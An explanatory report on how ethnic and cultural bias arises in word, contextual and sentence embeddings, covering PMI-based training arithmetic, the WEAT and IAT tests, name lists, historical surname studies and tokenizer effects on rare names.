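# Ethnic and Cultural Bias in Word and Sentence Embeddings: How Training Text Creates It, How It Is Measured, and How It Is Reduced

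## What embeddings are and what counts as ethnic or cultural bias in them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a sentence or a longer passage. Programs learn these numbers from large collections of text, so that words people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Embeddings have an ethnic or cultural bias when they also reflect the unequal ways people write about different groups and societies. For instance, first names common among Black Americans may be closer to unpleasant words than first names common among white Americans are. The vectors may also reflect one society's morals as though everyone shared them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reported the pattern in names in a widely used set of word embeddings, and its test became the model for most later ones.

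All embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea linguists put forward in the 1950s that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. Similar words need not appear near each other. Bryson (2017), in *FAQ for our semantics paper*, notes that "cat" and "dog" both fit after "I need to go home and feed my", but "justice" does not. A first name such as Emily or Lakisha has hardly any dictionary meaning, so its vector reflects little except the words that writers use around it.

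### Static, contextual and sentence embeddings

Researchers work with three kinds of embedding, and a bias test built for one does not automatically work on another.

A *static embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. The best-known programs for producing static embeddings are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). In the sentence "Virginia spent the summer with her aunt", "Virginia" has the same static vector as the US state, so the vector blends the two uses. This makes names harder to study. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) removed names such as "Virginia" and "May" before running any tests.

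A *contextual embedding* is a vector for a word that changes with the sentence around it. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute it anew for each sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example "The swimmer sat on the river bank", where "swimmer" and "river" give "bank" a different vector from the one it would have in a sentence about withdrawing money. Researchers can also average a word's contextual vectors to get something like a static vector. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), a study of newly coined words, did this with 500 sampled sentences for each new word.

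A *sentence embedding* is one vector for a whole sentence or passage. A search system might use these vectors to match the question "How do I renew my residence permit?" with a page headed "Extending your right to stay", although the two share almost no words. Early systems averaged the static vectors of the words in the sentence. Sentence-BERT and its successors start from a contextual model and adapt it so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. According to *StaRSE* (2026), these contextual systems now give the strongest sentence representations. Static vectors are still used because they need little computation, since the program only has to look up each word in a table and combine the results.

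### Cosine similarity

To say how close two vectors are, researchers nearly always use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors' entries position by position and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

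If *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling *a* to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of *a*, so the cosine similarity stays the same. Dividing by length matters because, when the entries are simple counts, common words have longer vectors than rare ones and would otherwise look similar to everything.

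The cosine of two word vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which each word is represented by three counts from Wikipedia: how often it occurs near "pie", near "data" and near "computer". The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, while that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions with no obvious meaning, and their cosines are much harder to interpret. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) warn in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of the 2017 paper, that the distances "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". A cosine of 0.2 between a name and the word "honest" means very little on its own, so bias tests check whether one set of names is closer to pleasant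 words than another set is.

### Where people use embeddings, and what text goes into them

Search engines use embeddings to find pages that match the meaning of a query. Matching systems use them to compare a résumé with a job advertisement, or a customer with a product. Classifiers that sort reviews as favourable or unfavourable take embeddings as input. Many chatbots use them for retrieval. The system embeds the user's question, fetches the passages with the closest vectors from a store of documents, and gives those passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Language models also have their own embeddings, which they use in the first step of processing any text.

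Embeddings are mostly trained on whatever text was available in bulk. The GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested were trained on text from Common Crawl, a crawl of the web. This text contained 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), 2.2 million of them distinct, and each distinct token received a vector of 300 numbers. Word2vec was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, and RoBERTa, a later contextual model from the BERT family, on English-language books, news articles, Wikipedia and other online writing. None of these collections was designed as a representative sample of humanity. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that their web text represents no single population, and that their results hint at a disproportionately American one.

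### Three meanings of "bias"

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any regularity that a program has learned from data. For example, vectors for flowers lie closer to those for pleasant words than vectors for insects do, a bias few people object to. The word can also mean a regularity that reflects a harmful stereotype, such as the link between African American names and unpleasant words. It can also mean unequal treatment of people, such as when a screening program ranks an applicant lower because of their name.

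Caliskan and colleagues keep these apart with separate terms. They use "bias" for prior information in general, which they regard as necessary for any intelligent action. Biases that derive from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour are "stereotyped", and actions that people or machines take on the basis of them are "prejudiced". So a vector can be stereotyped, but only an action can be prejudiced. (The 2016 version drew the line elsewhere and called the harmful biases themselves "prejudice".)

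Both versions imply that harm can't be identified from the numbers alone. Caliskan and colleagues found the flower result and the name result with the same arithmetic on the same vectors, so someone who knows the society has to judge that the first is innocent and the second is objectionable.

Asking whether an association is true also does little to settle whether it counts as bias. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of the job title to female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, suggests on this basis that stereotypes may be real regularities that society has decided to change. But Bryson also gives cases where accuracy is irrelevant. People associate the right hand with good and the left with bad, an old European prejudice with no factual basis. When psychologists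 tested Korean Americans and Japanese Americans, each group found its own names easier to pair with pleasant words.

That last result suggests how *cultural* bias can arise from text that shows no hostility to other groups. If people find their own group's names and habits pleasant, text that comes mostly from one society will tend to favour that society's names, habits and cultural norms (its common judgements of what is proper, normal or valued).

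Researchers have often been careless about what they mean by bias. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language systems, 54 of them on embeddings. They found that researchers used "racial bias" both for name vectors that lie near unpleasant words, which concerns people mentioned in a text, and for filters that score tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which concerns the people who write them. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish *representational harms*, where a system demeans or ignores a group, from *allocational harms*, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

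Blodgett and colleagues conclude that representational harms deserve attention in their own right, whether or not they affect decisions such as hiring. Swinger and colleagues take the more practical view that which biases are a problem depends on the application. I think the two views are compatible for anything a user actually sees. A search engine that returns demeaning results does harm even though it allocates no jobs or other resources. It is harder to say whom a skewed vector harms before anyone uses it, and whether such vectors lead to unequal hiring is a separate empirical question. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also separates associations from decisions in language models. A model that links a surname to an elite university shows a status association, but this alone does not establish that it will favour the surname in a later decision.

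### The Implicit Association Test

The standard bias tests for embeddings are based on a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. A participant uses two keys to sort words on a screen as fast as possible. In one round, the first key is for European American names and pleasant words, and the second is for African American names and unpleasant words. In another round, the names switch keys. If the participant is faster in the first arrangement, psychologists infer that the participant associates those pairs more strongly, since people respond faster to concepts closely linked in memory. The result always depends on all four categories, so it cannot show what someone feels about one group alone. Psychologists still dispute whether a single person's score is a valid measure of that person's attitudes,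 and some attribute part of the delay to the difficulty of the mixed sorting task. This dispute bears less directly on embeddings, which pool the writing of many people. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), developed by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, replaces response time with cosine similarity. They compare it loosely to an IAT averaged over a population, with the drawback that it cannot show how individual writers differ.

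### Names as stand-ins for ethnic groups

Like the IAT, most embedding tests represent an ethnic group by a list of first names or surnames. One reason is that the GloVe vectors cover only single words, so "Latoya" has a vector but "African American" does not. The other is that a researcher can change the name on a résumé and keep everything else the same, as the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did in a 2004 hiring experiment. Name vectors also carry a strong signal about demographic groups. When Swinger and colleagues had a program sort name vectors into 12 clusters, with no information about the people, the clusters followed race, age and gender, and one consisted of evidently Israeli names.

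American sources usually write "race" and take their categories from the US census. This report uses "ethnic group" because the same methods apply to divisions that "race" fits badly, such as caste, which Indian surnames often indicate.

A name can be a poor guide to who somebody is. Black and white parents in the United States choose many of the same names. Colonial governments forced Western names on Indigenous people, and many Chinese people adopt one for professional use. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of name-based tools with how nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. People who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African were mislabelled 55–75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those who identified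 as white, Chinese or Korean.

A newer method, described in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), identified ethnicity with up to 84.7% accuracy on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, compared with 68.2% for an older method that combines surnames with neighbourhood data. The older method tended to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthier areas. The newer method identified caste in Indian land records with 74.0% accuracy.

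These errors matter most for labeling individuals. An embedding test measures what writers associate with names that readers *perceive* as belonging to a group, and that perception is fairly dependable for strongly typical names. But readers also infer other things from names. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), human judges rated 56% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status. Language models given the same task labeled between 0% and 93% of those names that way, and no model did so for any white-coded name. A gap between two lists of names may therefore partly reflect differences in perceived class or familiarity.

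The choice of names also affects the result. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started from the 1,000 most frequent first names in each group and used an embedding model to select the 40 most distinctive. This gives a clean contrast but leaves out people whose names are common to more than one group. Caliskan and colleagues used the original IAT list, but some of its African American names were too rare in the web text. They dropped those names and deleted an equal number of European American names at random, which left 32 of the 50 names on each side.

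Even a good list of names is only one way to signal a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how language models respond to several kinds of cue, including explicit labels and dialect. The models responded more similarly to different groups signaled by the same kind of cue than to the same group signaled by different kinds.

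## How words that occur together become vectors that lie together

Word embedding programs learn only from how often words occur near each other. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found African American names closer to unpleasant words in vectors that GloVe had produced from these counts alone. The ethnic skew in those vectors must therefore come from the counts, and it can be traced through the arithmetic of training.

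### From text to vectors

The best-known version of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. The program goes through the text one word at a time and pairs each word with every neighbour inside a fixed window, often two to ten words on either side. In the sentence "The police questioned Owen about a theft", a window of two gives the pairs (Owen, police), (Owen, questioned), (Owen, about) and (Owen, a) for "Owen". "Theft" is three words away, so it isn't paired with the name.

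Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. Both start out as random numbers. For each pair, the program takes the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts it into the model's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the text. The program also makes up *k* fake pairs, such as (Owen, teaspoon), by drawing context words at random, with common words more likely to be drawn. A good model gives real pairs a high probability and fake pairs a low one.

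After each guess, the program corrects the vectors. If the pair is real, it adds a small multiple of the context's vector to the word's vector, which turns the word's vector towards the context's, and if the pair is fake, it subtracts the multiple, which turns the word's vector away. Worse guesses lead to larger corrections. The program adjusts the context vectors in the same way. After training on billions of pairs, researchers usually keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

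### Pointwise mutual information

The vectors settle where the pulls from real and fake pairs balance, and a standard measure from information theory describes that point. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a word *w* and a context *c* is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

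Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) is the number of pairs containing the word, #(c) is the number containing the context, and |D| is the total number of pairs. PMI is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that word2vec with *k* fake pairs for each real one does best when

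$$w\cdot c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

The pair (w,c) occurs #(w,c) times as a real pair. The program also draws it as a fake about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times, because it draws *k* contexts for every real pair containing *w*, and each draw has a #(c)/|D| chance of being *c*. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is the share of these occurrences that are real. The function σ gives exactly that share when the dot product equals the logarithm of the ratio of real to fake occurrences, which is the formula above. Since *k* is the same for all words, subtracting log *k* doesn't affect comparisons between them.

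The formula holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can only approximate the formula's PMI-based values, and frequent pairs influence the approximation more. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with *k* = 5. With vectors of 500 numbers, the result fell 36% short of the best possible value of the training objective, and with 1,000 numbers it fell about 7% short.

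GloVe gets to a similar place by another route. It first counts all the pairs in the text, then looks for the vectors that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij})^2$$

where X_ij is a weighted count of how often word *j* occurs near word *i*, and *w* and *u* are the word and context vectors. The function *f* gives common pairs more influence, up to a ceiling. The numbers *b* and *c* are offsets, one per word, which can absorb the fact that some words are common everywhere. What remains for the dot product to fit is close to PMI.

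### A worked example

Suppose a text yields one million pairs, and "crime" is the context in 2,000 of them. A rare name occurs in 1,000 pairs. By chance, the name and "crime" should appear together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they appear together 8 times, their PMI is ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.39. A more common name occurs in 10,000 pairs, so it should appear with "crime" 20 times. If it does, its PMI with "crime" is ln(20/20) = ln 1 = 0.

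| | Rare name | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs containing the name | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Meetings with "crime" expected by chance | 2 | 20 |
| Actual meetings with "crime" | 8 | 20 |
| PMI | 1.39 | 0 |
| Fake pairs with "crime", if *k* = 5 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Best dot product with "crime" | ln(8/10) = −0.22 | ln(20/100) = −1.61 |

Training places the rare name closer to "crime" than the common name is, even though the common name appears near "crime" more than twice as often. Closeness depends on the share of a name's pairs that involve "crime", which is 0.8% for the rare name and 0.2% for the common one.

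This means that a skew can arise without a single hostile or false sentence. Imagine a newspaper that mentions one group mostly in crime reports, and another group in crime reports but also in wedding notices, match reports and the business pages. Every article could be accurate, and the first group's names would still end up closer to "crime". (The rare name's PMI also rests on just eight meetings, so a few more articles could change it a lot.)

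### Names that never occur near a word

The formula above relates a word vector to a *context* vector, but a bias test compares two *word* vectors, such as those of a name and "crime". These can become similar even if the two words never occur together.

Suppose a name never occurs near "crime" but often occurs near "police". Each time it occurs near "police", training turns the name's vector towards the context vector of "police". The word "crime" also occurs near "police", so training turns its vector towards the same context vector. The two word vectors then point partly in the same direction, which raises their cosine similarity. Levy and Goldberg present this as an intuition and know of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words similar vectors, but experiments support it.

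Words can end up with similar vectors even when they share no neighbours. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde, 2019) gives the example of "Party" and "Government" in a collection of British texts. "Party" often follows "Communist" there, while "Government" follows "British" and hardly ever "Communist". But "Communist" and "British" both occur with words like "authorities", so their context vectors become similar, and training then moves the vectors for "Party" and "Government" in similar directions.

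To isolate this effect, Schlechtweg and colleagues generated artificial pairs for ten words that had no neighbours in common, although their neighbours did. Word2vec gave these words nearly identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 1.0. For ten words with no link of either kind, the average was 0.21. When they represented the words by a plain table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero, the average was 0 for both groups. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but not how large it is in natural text, where the two kinds of link are never so cleanly separated.

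Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, used English Wikipedia to find which shared context words contributed most to the similarity between "nurse" and a set of female words. The top five included "midwife", "matron" and "Filipina", so part of the apparent link between nursing and women in general comes from a word for women of one nationality. "Filipina" was also among the top five for "laborer".

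Rekabsaz and colleagues regard such contributions as noise. When they instead scored occupations by direct co-occurrence with female and male words, the scores followed women's actual share of US jobs more closely. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) found hardly any difference. The correlation with women's share was 0.69 for PMI alone and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. Neither group tested ethnic associations.

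An advantage of direct counts is that people can interpret them. Valentini and colleagues could calculate from the PMI scores that, in Wikipedia, "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to occur near female words as near male ones. Someone who has only the vectors can't tell whether a name is close to "crime" because writers mention the two together or because both occur near "police".

### Language models and sentence embeddings

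Language models learn from whole passages instead of single neighbours. A next-word model such as GPT-2 turns the text so far into a vector *h* and scores each word in its vocabulary by the dot product of *h* with that word's own vector. BERT's training program selects about 15% of the tokens and hides most of them behind a mask, and BERT predicts the selected tokens from the words on both sides. In both cases, training raises the probability of the word that the writer used.

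A model predicts a text best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. In the next-word model, a word's score should therefore equal log P(word | context) plus a constant shared by every word in that context. Levy and Goldberg derived nearly the same result for noise-contrastive estimation, an older way of training word vectors, where the best dot product is log P(word | context) − log *k*.

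This quantity is closely related to PMI, which is log P(word | context) minus the logarithm of the word's overall frequency. In the worked example, "crime" makes up 0.8% of the rare name's contexts and 0.2% of the common name's. A model given only the name has to reproduce those two figures to predict as well as possible, and the logarithm of their ratio is again 1.39. A model that treated both names alike would predict its training text less well, so the associations found by counting also appear in models trained to predict.

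Unlike a static embedding, the model normally uses the words around the name too. In "Owen pleaded guilty to the", the other words nearly determine what comes next, so the name matters little, but it has more influence in "Everyone on the street knew Owen for his". An association that a static embedding fixes in one vector can therefore be strong in one sentence and almost absent in another.

To turn a language model into a sentence embedding model, developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, or two sentences with the same meaning. This is called *contrastive training*: the program moves matching texts closer together and pushes other texts apart. For a text *a* that matches *b*, a common choice is to minimise

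$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(a,b_j)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over *b* and a batch of texts that don't match, and τ is a number that controls how heavily the loss penalises near misses. This is much like word2vec's real and fake pairs, with whole texts in place of words. The ideal score is again a form of PMI (up to an amount that depends only on *a*), this time measuring how much more often two texts are a match than chance would predict.

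Associations can survive contrastive training because the starting model already has them, and the training changes only what helps the model match the paired texts. Unless some pairs teach the model to give similar vectors to sentences that differ only in a name, the training does little to bring the names together. It can also add associations. If most questions that mention one group are paired with passages about crime, the model will learn to place questions that mention that group near passages about crime. Researchers have to measure the finished models to find out how strong the surviving associations are.

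### Tracing a bias score to newspaper articles

If associations come from the text, removing the right texts should remove them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and about 29,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. They wanted to know how much each article contributed to the WEAT score.

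The obvious method is to delete one article, train the embedding again and see how the score changes, but nobody can afford to do that 1.4 million times. Brunet and colleagues estimated the change instead:

1. Train GloVe once on the full text.
2. Subtract one article's word pairs from the counts.
3. Calculate how far the vectors of the test words would move in response, treating the context vectors and the offsets as fixed. With those fixed, each word's vector depends only on its own counts, so the calculation is fast.
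4. Compute the WEAT score again with the moved vectors, and repeat for the next article.

They tested these estimates by removing sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and training new embeddings on the remaining text. Removing one article at a time wouldn't have worked, because GloVe starts from random numbers, so scores differ slightly between training runs, which hides the effect of a typical article. The estimates closely matched the real changes (r² of at least 0.985). Removing 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated influence changed the score significantly, compared with two of the 36 sets chosen at random.

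One of the tests measured whether science words are closer to male words and arts words closer to female words. Removing the 1,000 *New York Times* articles that contributed most to this bias, or 0.07% of the total, reversed it. The same articles also affected word2vec. When Brunet and colleagues removed the top 10,000, less than 1% of the articles, its bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

Most of the influential articles were predictable. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, and an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it. But some of the most influential articles contained some of the test's male or female words and none of its science or arts words, only synonyms of them, so the indirect route also operates in real news text. A simpler search based on PMI counts missed much of this influence. In the Wikipedia text, removing the ten articles that the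 simpler search ranked highest lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten that Brunet and colleagues' method picked lowered it by 40%.

The reversal behind the 0.07% figure partly reflects how fragile the score is. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in the researchers' lists, and a few articles can change a rare word's vector a lot. The researchers also tested only the gender bias and a harmless one, that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. Names get their vectors from counts in the same way, so the method should work for them too, but the percentages could be very different.

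### A century of Asian surnames in American text

Another way to check whether vectors follow the text is to train them on text from different periods and compare the results with historical accounts and census records. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) did this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They used word2vec vectors trained separately on each decade of American text from the 1910s to the 1990s, drawn from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For the present day, they used the Google News vectors.

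They represented each ethnic group by the average vector of 20 surnames, and then measured how much closer a list of words, such as occupations or adjectives, was to one group than to the other:

$$\text{relative norm distance}=\sum_{m}\left(\lVert v_m-v_1\rVert-\lVert v_m-v_2\rVert\right)$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the average vectors of the two groups, v_m is the vector of a word on the list, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. A positive total means the words are closer to group two. Scores based on cosine similarity were nearly the same, with correlations above 0.95 in most cases.

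For each group, the preprint by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) starts with the 50 surnames that have the highest share of bearers from that group, out of the 5,000 most common US surnames, and the 50 surnames with the most bearers from the group. From these, it keeps the 20 that were most frequent in the historical text. The white list includes Harris, Nelson and Johnson, the Hispanic list Ruiz, Alvarez and Garcia, and the Asian list Wong, Huang and Chen. Most of the Asian names are Chinese, but the list also includes Khan, Singh and Kim.

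The method produced almost the same surnames for Black Americans as for white Americans. The two groups' average vectors would have been nearly identical, so Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out. The overlap also affects their reported results. Their white list contains Jackson, Robinson and Williams, which many Black Americans share, so the "white" vector partly reflects text about Black people.

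The lists also pick up words that aren't being used as people's names, because Garg and colleagues converted all words to lower case and used only single words. As a result, "hong" covers every mention of Hong Kong, and "shah" covers mentions of the rulers of Iran. Averaging over 20 names reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

#### Occupations

Garg and colleagues compared the Google News vectors with 2010 US census data on each ethnic group's share of the workers in each occupation. The occupations closest to Hispanic surnames included housekeeper, mason and janitor, and those closest to Asian surnames included professor, physicist and chemist. An occupation's closeness to Hispanic surnames accounted for about 28% of the variation in Hispanic Americans' share of its workers (r² = 0.279). For Asian Americans, the figure was only 6.5% (r² = 0.065, P = 0.041), and for women, in the same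 vectors, it was about 50%.

The link to the census is real but weak for Hispanic Americans, and almost absent for Asian Americans. The trend over time is more convincing. As Asian Americans' share of the occupations grew during the century, the words for those occupations moved closer, on average, to Asian surnames.

#### Adjectives

In 1910 the ten adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". By 1990 the top ten included "inhibited", "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive", which are closer to present-day stereotypes of Asian Americans. Garg and colleagues date the start of the change to around 1950, but the list for that year still includes "venomous", "unprincipled" and "predatory". A separate set of words used to describe outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", moved steadily away from Asian surnames over the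 century, except around the Second World War.

The adjective scores as a whole shifted sharply twice, between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. The first shift coincides with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration. The second coincides with the growth of a second generation born in the United States. Garg and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and don't claim to have found the causes. They also warn against reading much into the rank of any single word, because the vectors are noisy.

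Some independent evidence suggests that the adjectives reflect what people thought. Psychologists asked Princeton undergraduates in 1933, 1951 and 1969 which traits they associated with Chinese people. A trait's score in these surveys accounted for about 15% of the variation in its closeness to Chinese surnames in the same decade. Changes in the scores between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the closeness changed. Neither Princeton students nor the people who wrote published books were typical Americans, so the agreement may reflect educated opinion more than that of the country as a whole.

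Embeddings trained on news text also shift in response to events. Garg and colleagues trained GloVe on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows. Throughout the period, words related to Islam were closer to a list of terrorism words than words related to Christianity were, and the gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. The terrorism list also contains general words for war, such as "military", "soldier" and "enemy", so reporting on wars in Muslim countries would also widen the gap.

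For Black Americans, researchers have had to rely on first names, which differ more between Black and white Americans than surnames do. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) tested the first names used by Caliskan and colleagues in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text instead of the wider web. They replaced the short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with much longer lists of emotion words compiled by psychologists. Both groups' names were closer to positive than to negative emotion words, but the European American names were closer to the positive words than the African American names were.

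## How unequal coverage of groups and cultures distorts their vectors

Having too little training text about a group can skew its vectors, even if none of the text is hostile or one-sided. Writers may rarely mention the group's members, or they may write about them in another language or on pages that developers filter out before training.

### Chance and rare names

In the earlier example of one million pairs, "crime" is the context in 2,000. A name that occurs in only 100 pairs would be expected to appear with "crime" 100 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 times by chance. The actual count must be a whole number, nearly always 0 or 1. If it is 1, the PMI is ln(1/0.2) = ln 5 = 1.61, which is higher than the 1.39 for the name that appeared with "crime" eight times when two were expected by chance.

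Among 100 such names with no real connection to crime, about 18 would appear with "crime" at least once by chance and get a PMI of 1.61 or more. The other 82 would never appear with it, and training would push their vectors away from it. Chance has much less effect on a name that occurs in 10,000 pairs. The expected number of pairs with "crime" is then 20, and about two times in three the actual number will be between 16 and 24, which gives a PMI between −0.22 and 0.18.

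Chance alone makes the vectors of rare names erratic, not uniformly unpleasant, because a rare name is just as likely to appear near a pleasant word as near an equally common unpleasant one. The vectors of a whole group shift the same way if the few mentions of its names come from the same kind of text. This can easily happen, since with a window of five words on each side, 100 word pairs come from only ten mentions of a name, which could all be in one article.

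### Rare names in language models

A language model stores a starting vector for each piece of text in a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from strings that are common in a sample of text. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these pieces. A common name is usually a single piece with its own vector. The tokenizer splits a rare name into several pieces, for example "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", and the model has to combine their vectors.

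Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in copies or reconstructions of the text used to train four models. They labeled each name with the gender and ethnic group of most of its bearers. The table shows the counts for Wikipedia, which supplied much of BERT's training text, and the share of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

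| Names typical of | Median count in Wikipedia | Kept whole by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

They then measured how much a name's contextual vector changes with the sentence. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", replaced it with each of the other names, and calculated each name's self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models, with rank correlations between frequency and self-similarity from −0.52 to −0.76. In the BERT layer that best captured word meaning, average self-similarity was 0.77 for whole names and 0.84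 for split ones. This suggests that the surrounding sentence weakens a rare name's associations less than a common name's.

Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the uniformity to overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts seen in training. Their evidence was that the vectors of rare names moved further from their starting values as they passed through the model. But *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a bug in the code, and the corrected calculation showed no significant link between a name's frequency and this movement. The erratum doesn't affect the results on splitting and self-similarity.

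The evidence that rare names are also more associated with unpleasantness is weak. Among non-white names in BERT, frequency had a correlation of 0.49 with pleasantness when measured with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but −0.02 with eight of each. In GPT-2, both correlations were close to zero. (Frequency can also distort the association scores, as a later section discusses.) Rarity does seem to affect models' predictions. *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, 2023) found that less frequent names led to predictions that diverged from those for common names.

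Newer tokenizers still split names unequally across groups. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers used with language models. Only 4,052 names were whole in all of them. Among 7,469 of the more common names, at least one tokenizer kept 47.2% of the white names whole, 46.4% of the Asian and Pacific Islander names, and 17.6% of the Black names. After adjustment for length and for frequency in the register, the odds of being kept whole were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names. The remaining gap may reflect how often names appear in web text, where a name can be rarer than it is among voters.

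To test whether splitting a name affects how a model processes it, Nayeem and Rafiei paired names kept as a single token with names split into several, matching them for ethnic group, gender, frequency and length. They then measured the probability a middle layer gave to adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" when the model assessed a person with each name. Across three models, whole names shifted two to three percentage points of probability towards adjectives for promise, competence and trustworthiness. In a medical assessment, however, they also shifted it towards "worried" and "ill". Having a single token therefore seems to strengthen whichever association is relevant to the task, rather than make a name more pleasant. The hiring and medical differences had reversed by the final layer, so they don't show whom a model would favour.

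Splitting names into several tokens can't explain all the differences between ethnic groups. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and recorded how often a BERT model chose wrong answers containing particular words. For "Nichelle", it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 3.28% of the time. These error patterns perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token. They also separated whole names from split ones within the same group. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

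*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found no visible effect of token count when five small models chose which of two names best completed a sentence. However, the names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s, so the test provides little evidence about rare names.

### What web filters leave out

Developers usually filter web text before training on it. They remove pages that seem obscene, badly written or in the wrong language, and each filter changes whose writing remains.

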